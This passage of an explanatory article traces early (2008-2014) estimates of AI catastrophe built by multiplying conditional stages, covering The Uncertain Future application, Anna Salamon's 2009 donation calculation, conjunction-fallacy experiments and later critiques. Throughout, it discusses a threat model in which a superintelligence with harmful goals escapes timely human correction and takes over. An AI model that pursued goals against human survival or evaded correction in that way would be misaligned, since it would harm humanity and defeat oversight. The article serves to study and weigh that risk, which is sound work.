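# Early estimates of AI catastrophe built by multiplying conditional stages, 2008 to 2014

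## How a catastrophe estimate is built from stages

Between about 2008 and 2014 a small circle of researchers, donors and critics tried to estimate how likely it was that artificial intelligence would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Nothing of the kind had happened before, so they had no past frequency to go by. They divided the catastrophe into stages and judged each one separately. A stage, in this sense, is an event that must occur for the outcome to come about by a particular route. The lists differed in length and wording, but the common pattern had four stages:

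1. Someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks.
2. That AI becomes a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.
3. The superintelligence has goals that conflict with human survival or values.
4. Nobody corrects it in time.

Some writers gave each stage a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. Others listed the stages without numbers, and critics used the same method to argue that the risk was small.

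The usual mechanism for the second stage was an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier. Anna Salamon, a researcher who gave one of the early estimates, compared intelligence to a lever in a 2009 talk. Wood (2009) summarised her point in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*: the smarter an agent is, the more ways it has to reach its goal. This is as true of harmful goals as of good ones, which is why there is a third stage.

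Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity at the centre of this activity. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It called the kind of AI in stage three "unfriendly AI". In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the charity's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the charity agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, when MIRI (2013) announced the change.

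The wish for a number came partly from how the Institute raised money. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match other people's gifts. The appeal opened with the idea of "optimal philanthropy", defined as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent". An expected benefit is the probability of a benefit multiplied by its size. A donor who applies that standard needs some figure for how likely an AI disaster is to compare AI research with, say, malaria nets, because no donation can remove more risk than there is. Salamon had made a related case at the 2009 Summit, in a closing talk billed as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". According to The New Atlantis, Salamon argued that people would reach their goals far more efficiently if they did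 a little strategic thinking first.

The method had a scientific motive too. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story about the coming decades and attached no probabilities to it. Policymakers who listened to such stories would neglect the broad category of "everything else". Separate stages also let people who disagree about AI find the component on which they differ and argue about that.

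### Multiplying along a chain

The arithmetic rests on one theorem. Write P(B|A) for the conditional probability of B, that is, the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. The chain rule then gives the probability that four events A, B, C and D all occur:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C)

The rule holds even when the events are dependent, provided each factor after the first is the probability of that stage given all the earlier ones. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

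| Stage | Probability, given the stages before it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It becomes superintelligent | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Its goals are harmful | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Our imaginary estimator gives every stage a probability of at least 50%, but the product is 14%. Adding stages would lower the estimate further unless they were certain. Yudkowsky later coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a falsely low probability in this way.

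It is easy to put the wrong number into the middle column. Suppose that for stage two the estimator asks, "How likely is it that a superintelligence will ever exist?" On the figures in the table the answer is 0.56, because a superintelligence of this kind needs AGI first and AGI may never come. With 0.56 in place of 0.7 the product is 0.8 × 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.112. The doubt about AGI has gone in twice. An estimator who makes the same mistake at every later stage gets 0.8 × 0.56 × 0.28 × 0.14, which is less than 2%, an eighth of the correct result. (The last of those four factors was already the correct result.)

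The error can also make the estimate too high. If developers let an AI improve itself only after testing its goals, harmful goals might turn up in 70% of all AGIs but in only half of those that become superintelligent. An estimator who uses the general figure of 0.7 at stage three gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.196 instead of 0.14. At each stage, the estimator therefore has to assume that all the earlier stages have happened and ask what else would then be true, including who built the AI, how fast, and with what precautions.

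### Routes joined by "or"

A chain of this kind is a conjunctive model, in which the outcome requires several conditions to all hold. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that the disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable condition in a disjunctive one.

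If there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 10%, the probability that none occurs is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the probability of disaster is 27.1%. If disaster required all three events, its probability would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. The 27.1% figure also depends on the routes being independent. If a common cause made them always occur together, the probability of disaster would be 10%, and if no two of them could occur together, it would be 30%.

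Whether an argument looks conjunctive depends on which outcome its author breaks into required conditions. Catastrophe by the four-stage route requires all four stages, so the failure of any one blocks that route. Arguments for safety can also require several conditions to hold. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter written at the Institute, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against arguments that a danger is harmless because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could mean extinction. Yudkowsky also classed human extinction within a century as a disjunctive event, because any of several dangers could cause it, including unforeseen ones.

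This bears directly on what the 14% means. It is the probability of catastrophe by one route. The total risk also includes every other route:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by the chain) + P(catastrophe in some other way)

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that in the 86% of cases where at least one stage fails there is still a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe of another sort. The total is then 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.226. The second term is zero, and the product equals the whole risk, only if every stage is necessary for a catastrophe. The fourth stage is necessary almost by definition, because a timely correction means no catastrophe. It is less clear that the second and third are. A very large number of AGIs no cleverer than people might do enormous damage, and so might a superintelligence that faithfully obeys a tyrant. An author can fix this by wording a stage more broadly ("AI gains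 enough power to do it"), though the probability of a broad stage is harder to estimate. The product also assumes that a catastrophe is certain once every stage has occurred. If an uncorrected, hostile superintelligence might still leave humanity alive, the chain needs a fifth factor.

A real disaster is unlikely to fit either pure structure. It may happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Engineers draw such mixtures as fault trees, which are diagrams used to calculate the probability of a failure from the probabilities of its causes.

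### How people judge "and" and "or"

Both sides in the later dispute appealed to experiments on probability judgement. The best known are in Tversky and Kahneman (1983). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* describes an imaginary woman, Linda, who is 31, outspoken and a philosophy graduate, and who as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The error was less common when the researchers changed the task. In another group, 56% chose the conjunction when asked which statement they would bet on for $10. Among 64 graduate students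 who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction as more likely when they used a rating scale.

A second experiment was closer to AI forecasting. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second group's mean was over three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

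Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a hypothetical cause misleads people because they find it more natural to judge the probability of the effect given the cause, P(B|A), than the probability of both, and so let P(B|A) influence their estimate of P(A and B). One of their results suggests that dividing the question helps. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 31% did so when first asked to estimate the percentage of men over 55.

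These results do not show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it. In the forecasting experiment, the analysts who read about Poland may also have learned of a plausible cause that the first group had not considered, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) likewise attribute much of the effect to learning. A list of stages for an AI catastrophe could make a story seem more plausible than it is, or it could alert readers to a real possibility.

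Readers of the AI estimates already knew the Istanbul experiment from Yudkowsky's (2007) *Burdensome Details*, originally a blog post and now on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the later argument took place. Yudkowsky advised forecasters to recoil from the word "and", and to cut the probability of the Polish scenario by a factor of at least four. The essay treated each added detail as a burden that needed its own evidence. A companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, applied the lesson to the number of details in futurists' predictions.

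In Yudkowsky's worked example, the claim that Ronald Reagan would cut federal support to local governments has one bit of improbability, and the claim that he would support unwed mothers has four. Each bit halves the probability, so the pair has five bits, or ½ × 1/16 = 1/32. This multiplication treats the two events as independent, but a reader objected in the comments that Reagan might have granted the support as part of a deal that also cut spending. Given such a deal, the second claim adds almost no improbability to the first, though the pair still cannot be more likely than the support alone. Yudkowsky also touched on the opposite argument, based on disjunction, when he wrote that forecasters should have considered that the United States and the Soviet Union might break off relations for any reason.

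Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested both structures by having people choose between bets on drawing marbles. One bet was a single draw from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble replaced before the next draw (0.9⁷, or about 48%). The last paid out on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (about 52%). Most people preferred the seven in a row to the even bet, and the even bet to the last one, so they chose the worse gamble both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that the judged probability of a compound event is biased towards the probability of its components. People therefore overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will.

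Yudkowsky repeated this finding in the 2006 chapter, crediting Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work. The finding gives some support to both sides. If intuition overestimates the probability of long chains of events, then a critic who multiplies out the stages of an AI catastrophe is correcting a known bias. But if it also underestimates outcomes with many possible causes, someone who finds extinction hard to believe may be underestimating the risk.

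The second half of the finding, that people underestimate the chance of at least one success in many tries, is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, reproduced the marble result with 300 adults. Twenty draws from a jar with one red marble in twenty give a 64% chance of at least one red, yet 74 of the 100 people who could choose between that and a single draw with a 60% chance took the single draw. But when people were asked about pressing a button a hundred times, with a one in a hundred chance of a prize each time, they overestimated the chance of winning at least once, which is 63%. Yousif and Keil suspect that people imagine the presses as connected, as though each failure made the next press more likely to win. An argument about AI that relies on the bias therefore has to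 show that people think of the separate routes to catastrophe the way they think of draws from a jar.

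## The Uncertain Future (2009): a model of the first stage

The Singularity Institute built a web application, The Uncertain Future, that modeled the first of the four stages, the arrival of human-level AI. Users entered their beliefs about technology as probabilities, and the program calculated when human-level AI would arrive if those beliefs were right. According to *Uncertain Future*, the Institute's notes accompanying the program's code, seven people did most of the work in the summer of 2008. Five of them, including Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon, wrote *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* about the application for a conference in Spain in July 2009. The Institute announced its release that December.

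The developers defined "human-level" AI as a little below full AGI. According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI qualified if it could pursue complex goals, make plans, work with other minds and apply its experience to a problem. It could be worse than people at some things, and it did not have to be conscious.

### The four questions

The opening page of The Uncertain Future, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, set out four questions. The first was whether human-level AI is possible in principle, and users answered with a single percentage. They could also load a figure that the developers had inferred from a well-known thinker's writings, such as 90% for the physicist Stephen Hawking or 5% for the philosopher John Searle. The figure for Searle is doubtful because he had argued that running a program is not sufficient for thinking, while the application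 only required an AI to solve problems as well as a person does, whether or not it thinks. Someone who agreed with Searle could therefore have entered 95% without contradiction.

The second question was how long human-level AI would take under "business as usual", meaning with no catastrophe and no technology that greatly improves researchers' brains. The developers distinguished two ways of building it. One was to copy the human brain in software, which they called "neuromorphic" AI, and the other was to use any other design. The help page *A5 Math* gives the calculation for brain copying. For the year 2030 it is:

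P(brain-copying AI) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by 2030) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by 2030)

This is a small conjunctive model inside the first stage. The program repeated the multiplication for each year up to 2070.

The hardware term in turn depends on three quantities: how much computing power a dollar buys, how many dollars the best-funded project has, and how much computing power a brain simulation needs. The project has enough hardware if the first multiplied by the second is at least as large as the third. Users did not have to commit themselves to one value for any of these. They adjusted a curve on the screen to show how likely they thought each value was. For the price of computing, they drew a curve over the year in which Moore's law would end. (Moore's law is the pattern in which the number of transistors on an affordable chip doubles about every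 two years.)

People disagreed widely about some of these quantities. For the computing power needed to simulate a brain, one suggested curve, based on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's work, centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Another, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, centred on about 2 × 10¹⁹, over 60,000 times as many. The developers therefore used lognormal curves, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ are equally far from a best guess of 10¹⁸.

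Suppose a user's best guesses are that a simulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the project will have $100 million (10⁸ dollars). Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁰ operations per second. If the standard deviations of the two guesses are 1.2 and 0.5 powers of ten, the standard deviation of this requirement is √(1.2² + 0.5²), or 1.3 powers of ten. If a dollar buys 10¹¹·¹ operations per second in 2040, that is 1.1 powers of ten above the central requirement, or about 0.85 standard deviations, so the probability of enough hardware is about 80%. This example treats the price of computing in 2040 as known, but the application treated it as uncertain too.

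For AI of any other design, users drew just one curve, over the date of its arrival.

The third question was about catastrophes that would set research back by decades or more. Users gave one set of estimates for nuclear war and another for all other catastrophes, such as an engineered plague or an economic collapse. Each set contained a yearly risk for 2010 and for 2070, with a margin of uncertainty, and the program filled in the years between. As *A8 Math* explains, the program also gave the world a fixed "disaster-proneness", so a world surprisingly prone to nuclear war in 2010 was still surprisingly prone to it in 2070.

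That assumption makes a large difference. At a known rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in sixty years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it still averages 1%, but the chance of disaster is about 6% at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one, for an average of 37%. At the higher rate, a disaster has probably happened well before the sixty years are up, so the later years add little to the total chance.

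The last question was how much "brain-boosting methods" would speed up research. One candidate was iterated embryo selection, a technique not yet developed, in which laboratories would breed several generations of embryos and keep those with the desired genes each time. *A9 Math* counts progress in research years. If enhanced scientists have produced ten extra years' worth of progress by 2050, an AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050. The developers started with 100,000 researchers and had the selected children join them at age 20, so embryo selection could not speed up research before 2030. They also assumed that a million researchers achieve as much in one year as a thousand do in a thousand years. This overstates what large teams can achieve, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

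### How the program combined the answers

Rayhawk and colleagues described the program as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. It applies the chain rule but leaves out conditions that make no difference. Once we know how much computing power a project has, for example, it no longer matters how long Moore's law lasted. In the continuous-time version, events can happen at any moment, and the state of their causes determines how likely they are to happen in the next short interval. The rate of nuclear war, for instance, differs between a dangerous world and a safe one.

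The developers fixed the causes in the diagram and the arrows between them, so users could change only the numbers. A user who believed that a race between governments would speed up research, for example, could account for it only indirectly, by shifting the curves.

The table follows an imaginary user's answers through to 2040. The 80% for hardware comes from the example above, and the other inputs are made up.

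| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is possible in principle | input | 90% |
| Enough hardware by 2040 | input | 80% |
| Enough knowledge of the brain by 2040 | input | 50% |
| Brain-copying AI, if AI is possible | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| AI of another design, if AI is possible | input | 25% |
| AI of either kind, if AI is possible | 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 | 55% |
| AI by 2040 under business as usual | 0.9 × 0.55 | 49.5% |
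| AI by 2040 with five extra research years | business-as-usual figure for 2045 | 55% |
| Catastrophe by 2040 | input | 20% |
| AI or catastrophe by 2040 | 0.55 + 0.2 − 0.55 × 0.2 | 64% |

Brain copying requires everything on its list, but either kind of AI is enough for human-level AI, so the program used both "and" and "or". The developers note in *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* that they treated the two kinds as independent. This is valid only if the calculation first assumes that AI is possible, as the table does, because otherwise both kinds fail. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is possible, and is sure that both kinds will exist by 2070 if it is, treating the two as independent from the outset would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. The right answer is 50%.

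The independence assumption causes errors elsewhere in the model too, and the developers listed it first among the model's inaccuracies. Their example was the level of detail at which software must copy the brain. A working copy that has to include individual neurons will need both more hardware and more knowledge than a coarse one. In the table, the chance of having both enough hardware and enough knowledge is 40%, but it would be 50% if the two were as strongly correlated as possible. The developers concluded that a realistic model would put more probability on both very early arrival and long stagnation.

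### Reasons for dividing the question

Rayhawk and colleagues wanted users to think about causes they might otherwise have overlooked, such as nuclear war or methods of making scientists cleverer. Separate questions also let users rely on experts for some answers and not others. In the paper's example, a user called Bob knows little about nuclear risk, so he adopts the expert consensus on it and makes his own estimates for the subjects he knows.

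According to the paper, the "mainline" scenario held only a minority of the total probability for many users. The mainline is the storyline a user expects, in which each uncertain quantity turns out roughly as they think most likely. The paper gives no figures for how many users this was true of or how small the minority was, but the claim is believable because a storyline with five independent parts, each 70% likely, has only about a 17% chance of coming true in full.

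A storyline can be improbable even if human-level AI is not, because the storyline also fails if AI arrives earlier, by another method, or after a delay. Under business as usual, our imaginary user gives brain copying by 2040 a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) but gives AI of some kind 49.5%. Someone confident that AI will not come this century may also be relying on a storyline, perhaps one in which chips stop improving and neuroscience stays too hard.

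In the FAQ, the developers gave a more modest reason for estimating piece by piece: two ways of reaching an answer are better than one. If a user's overall impression differs greatly from the total calculated from the parts, at least one of them must be wrong. The user may have combined the parts badly, in which case the program's total is an improvement. But the overall impression may rest on information that none of the parts captured, and then, the developers wrote, it is less obvious which estimate is better.

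### Made-up probabilities

Many of the inputs were guesses about technologies that did not exist. The developers defended asking for them by arguing that people already act on such guesses. A pedestrian crossing a road looks out for cars but not for falling anvils, despite having no statistics on anvils. The developers therefore interpreted a probability as betting odds, meaning how much a person would risk on being right. They also rejected the idea that ignorance makes everything 50% likely, since a human colony on Mars is more likely than one on Neptune even though nobody has data on space colonies.

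The developers admitted that made-up probabilities go wrong in predictable ways. People are usually overconfident, so the developers advised users to widen their curves. People also drift towards any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The application's default values and suggested expert curves were an obvious source of anchoring, and the developers warned that anyone who started from a default would probably adjust it too little. They suggested clearing one's mind and taking the questionnaire again, because averaging guesses made at different times can improve accuracy. They also told users not to shade their estimates out of caution, arguing that caution applies to actions and not to beliefs.

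They wrote that a user who gives 5% to something whose real probability is one in a million will "probably be OK", since most things rated at 5% should turn out not to happen, and that the opposite error would be much more frightening. This reassurance is fair for a single belief but weaker for a chain of conditional stages. If the 5% is one factor in a product, the whole product is 50,000 times too high, which would badly mislead a donor who relied on it.

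### Where the model stops

Each run of the model ended when human-level AI arrived, a catastrophe halted research, or the year reached 2070. The final graph, which *A10 Math* explains, showed the probability that AI or a disaster had disrupted business as usual by each year. The 64% in the table is this probability. It includes cases where AI turns out well and disasters such as nuclear war, so it is not the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. It also differs from the probability of the first stage. For our imaginary user, the chance that AI arrives by 2040 before any disaster is between 44% (0.55 × 0.8) and 55%, depending on the order of events.

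The developers addressed the later stages in the FAQ, where they wrote that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic if the AI lacked human-friendly goals or drifted away from them. But the application had no questions about whether AI would become superintelligent, what goals it would have, or whether anyone could correct it, so a user who wanted an estimate of AI catastrophe had to supply those judgments separately. The model also gave the chance of AI by a certain date, whereas a chain that begins "someone builds AGI" may not have a time limit.

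Some of the model's emphasis now looks misplaced. Users answered several detailed questions about copying the brain and only one covering all other designs, but today's leading systems are trained neural networks that weren't made by copying a brain. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* suggested computer budgets from $1 million or less up to about $500 million for the best-funded brain-copying project. Leading AI companies now spend far more on computers.

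Many researchers now expect human-level AI within a few years, so someone making the estimate today might consider the first stage nearly certain. In the invented four-stage chain given earlier, increasing that stage from 0.8 to 1 raises the product only from 14% to 17.5%. The rest of the uncertainty is in the later stages, for which Salamon gave her own figures in a 2009 calculation.

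## Anna Salamon's calculation of 2009

Salamon gave the last talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, held in New York on October 3 and 4. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists the talk as "How much it matters to know what matters". The Uncertain Future had stopped at the arrival of human-level AI. Salamon continued from that point, estimating the danger from AI, the chance of averting it, and from these the number of lives that a small donation might save.

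A LessWrong user set out the talk's four figures in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. Each product in the table includes every row down to that point.

| Step | Figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies otherwise | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards would kill us | 80% | 64% |
| We manage safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 7.7% |

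The calculation gives exactly 7.68%, but the LessWrong user reports it as 7%. The reporter who covered the Summit for The New Atlantis also heard 7%, so Salamon probably rounded the figure herself.

These figures do not match the usual four stages exactly. The first 80% covers the first stage, with no deadline except that humanity must not die of something else first. The next 80% combines superintelligence and harmful goals, since an AI that would kill everyone needs both the power to do it and some reason to. "We manage safeguards" is the fourth stage, but with the probability of success instead of failure. The 30% is the probability that the work already under way would be the reason for that success, which is not a stage of the catastrophe.

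The LessWrong user worded the second row as "Probability that AI will kill us". Taken literally, that would make the multiplication invalid, because it leaves no chance for safeguards to prevent the deaths. A commenter added the missing condition from the talk, where the 80% applied to AI "without safeguards". That figure is therefore conditional on nobody taking precautions.

### What the 7% measures

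The New Atlantis reporter took 7% to be the risk from AI and guessed that Salamon meant "a 7 percent chance of the world ending". When a puzzled reader asked, the LessWrong user explained it as the chance that the Singularity Institute's current work would save the world. The LessWrong user's reading fits the arithmetic better. Raising the chance of managing safeguards from 40% to 60% raises the product from 7.7% to 11.5%, but the probability that the world ends should not rise when people get better at preventing it.

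The inputs imply a probability of catastrophe, although neither account attributes one to Salamon. If the 40% is the chance of safeguards in the cases where AI would otherwise kill everyone, the four figures give the possible outcomes the following probabilities.

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| AI is harmless even without safeguards | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
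| AI is dangerous, and current work supplies the safeguards | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.7% |
| AI is dangerous, and safeguards would have come anyway | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 17.9% |
| AI is dangerous and nobody manages safeguards | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 38.4% |

The last row gives the probability of catastrophe as 38%, more than five times the figure the reporter came away with. Without the current work, the 7.7% would be added to that, making the risk 46%. Salamon's 7% is the difference between these two risks, and a donor could not have worked out either risk from the 7% alone.

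The 38% probability of catastrophe depends on what the 40% means. If 40% is instead the chance that safeguards are possible, and 30% is the chance that anyone finds them, then only 12% of the dangerous cases end well. The probability of catastrophe becomes 0.64 × 0.88, or 56%, while the benefit of current work stays at 7.7%.

Or the 40% may be an average over all the cases in which someone builds AI, harmless or not. People might well manage safeguards more often when the AI is harmless. If they succeed in 80% of the harmless cases and 30% of the dangerous ones, the average is still 40% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), but the probability of catastrophe becomes 45% and the benefit drops to 5.8%. The invented chain earlier contained the same mistake, using a figure for AI in general where it needed one for the cases remaining after the previous stages. The wording "we manage safeguards" fits the 38%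 reading most naturally, but the other readings are possible.

For comparison, in a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Salamon's implied 38% is slightly above the mean.

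The two figures are not directly comparable. The survey question had a deadline and Salamon's inputs have none, which should make the survey's answers lower. But the survey also included disempowerment, where people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and it did not restrict the cause to AI, both of which should make its answers higher. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The respondents were also much surer of the first stage than Salamon had been, with 73% of them expecting at least even odds of AGI by 2035. Setting that stage to 100% and keeping Salamon's other inputs gives a 48% probability of catastrophe.

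The rough agreement is also weak confirmation. The survey's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated attention, and anyone who worked at the Singularity Institute in 2009 thought so too.

### From 7% to 800 lives

Salamon next factored in the number of people at stake, which The New Atlantis gives as about 7 billion, although Salamon had used 6.7 billion in the Summit's opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. Seven percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected lives saved. The work saves everyone in about seven cases out of a hundred and nobody in the rest, because it either fails or isn't needed.

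Multiplying by 7 billion assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Some later estimates separate an AI takeover from the deaths that follow. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, guesses that if AI takes over, about half of the people alive will die in expectation, and that extinction is about 25% likely. Someone who read Salamon's second figure as the chance of a takeover and used Greenblatt's guess would have to halve the number of lives in her calculation.

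Salamon then gave a figure for donations: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." A commenter quoted these words from a transcript, at 12 minutes and 31 seconds into the talk, in a discussion of a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). Salamon said "also" because she had just given the same figure for half a day of someone's time. The slide on the screen made the same point, so she had not misspoken.

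We can infer from this the total effort that Salamon was dividing by. Eight hundred lives per $100 is 8 lives per dollar, so 490 million lives correspond to about $61 million, or $67 million with the unrounded 7.68%. At 800 lives per half-day, they correspond to 612,500 half-days. That is roughly 1,200 years of work at 250 working days a year, or twelve years for a hundred researchers.

The two totals agree if half a day of work costs $100, or about $50,000 a year. That is a plausible cost for a researcher at a small charity, which suggests that Salamon expressed a single total in two units. If so, a researcher and the donor who pays the researcher's salary cannot both take full credit for the 800 lives.

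The $61 million also helps show whose "current work" the talk was about. The LessWrong user took it to be the Institute's. But the Institute was running on less than a million dollars a year around then, so $61 million would have funded it for over six decades. Either Salamon was counting a very long stretch of the Institute's future, or the total covered a much wider effort to make AI turn out well. The wider reading fits the arithmetic better. The 2011 appeal had a goal of $250,000 with matching gifts, which at 8 lives per dollar would save 2 million lives. On the wider reading, that estimate holds only if a dollar to the Institute does as much good as the average dollar in the whole effort.

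Even then, a donor needs to know what the next $100 would change, not the average. Safeguards for AI may either work or not, so half of a solution might save nobody. Dividing the total evenly is still fair if no one knows how much money a solution takes and each $100 is equally likely to complete it. The next $100 is worth more than average if most of the useful work comes early, but it may be worth almost nothing if $61 million is far too little.

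Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and advised them to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said she had discussed it with many people and found that "the bargain seems robust". She thought the result might be ten times smaller in a "soft takeoff", where AI improves gradually instead of suddenly, but that the purchase would still be extraordinary.

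Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar works out to about 12 cents a life. A few years later GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that saving a life with malaria nets cost about $1,600, nearly 13,000 times as much. Halving all four of Salamon's probabilities would raise her figure to only $2 a life. The nets would be equally cost-effective only if the 7% fell to about one in 180,000, with her other figures unchanged.

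However, this test only covers errors of the size that people usually consider. The 30% was a guess at how often a small group's efforts would be decisive for the human race, in a field with no previous successes or failures to count. It could be wrong by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell.

One sceptic in a later online discussion disputed this part of the chain, guessing that all possible research on existential risks, with unlimited funding, could lower the total risk by only about one percentage point. Another participant replied by doubting that anyone could be 97% confident that humanity has so little control over its future. Their disagreement has little to do with how dangerous AI is, since someone could accept all of Salamon's figures about the danger and still think the donation hopeless.

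### Clean and messy AI

The LessWrong user did not dispute Salamon's figures but thought they applied to only one kind of world. In that world, intelligence is a definite quantity, like the number of neutrons in a reactor, and AI arrives fast and is conceptually "clean". The user gave this world a probability of 20% and gave 60% to a "slow and messy" world, where intelligence depends on its surroundings, as fitness does in evolution, and an AI develops through experiment as well as proof. The remaining 20% covered all other possibilities.

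The user lowered three of the four figures for the messy world, reasoning that people there were less likely to succeed in building AI and that safeguards would have to work for longer. The last two rows below follow from the user's inputs.

| | Clean AI | Messy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 20% | 60% |
| Someone builds AI | 80% | 70% |
| AI without safeguards would kill us | 80% | 80% |
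| We manage safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 20% |
| Benefit within this world | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Benefit, weighted by the world's probability | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Catastrophe within this world | 38.4% | 39.2% |

Rounding at each step, the user got 1.4% and 1.8% for the weighted benefits and called them equal for practical purposes. In the last row, current work is worth less than half as much in the messy world as in the clean one, even though the catastrophe is about as likely in both, because a lower chance of AI offsets a lower chance of safeguards. Anyone who mistook the product for the risk, as the New Atlantis reporter did, would conclude that messy AI is safer.

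Adding 1.4% and 1.8% would give the wrong value for a donation, because the two figures come from different work. The Singularity Institute was studying clean AI. For the messy world, the user had to imagine a second institute working to make messy AI safe, and none existed.

The user also argued that the real Institute might do harm in the messy world if it discouraged research on messy AI and so left people unprepared for the kind that actually arrived. A product of probabilities cannot be negative, so this harm has to be subtracted separately. On the user's weights, the 1.5% benefit from clean AI would vanish if the same work raised the risk in the messy world by only about 2.5 percentage points (0.015 ÷ 0.6).

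Commenters disputed whether the two programmes conflict. One saw no reason to suppress either kind of research, because whichever kind isn't the solution won't work, and even failed research can supply ideas to successful research. Another thought the Institute was right to concentrate on clean AI because most academics worked on messy AI, so an extra hour spent on clean AI would achieve more. The user replied that hardly any of those academics were trying to make messy AI safe.

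Later developments have supported the user's weights. Training a neural network takes long experimentation, so today's leading systems fall on the messy side, but they have not been slow. The user tied "slow" to "messy", which left the combination of fast and messy in the unexamined 20%. Neither the 70% nor the 30% for the messy world was meant to cover it.

Some readers objected to the whole exercise. One said that a statement such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content, and preferred a rough comparison with similar cases, arguing that people delude themselves more easily with long chains of reasoning than with surface similarities. The user conceded that the figures could all be much smaller and wanted readers to look at "the general shape of the problem". Another commenter had built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the defaults, and found that almost any research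 on existential risk gave huge returns. This weakens the calculation as a guide to giving, because if nearly every set of inputs gives huge returns, the result depends more on the figure of 7 billion than on the inputs about AI.

### A model from the 2011 minicamp

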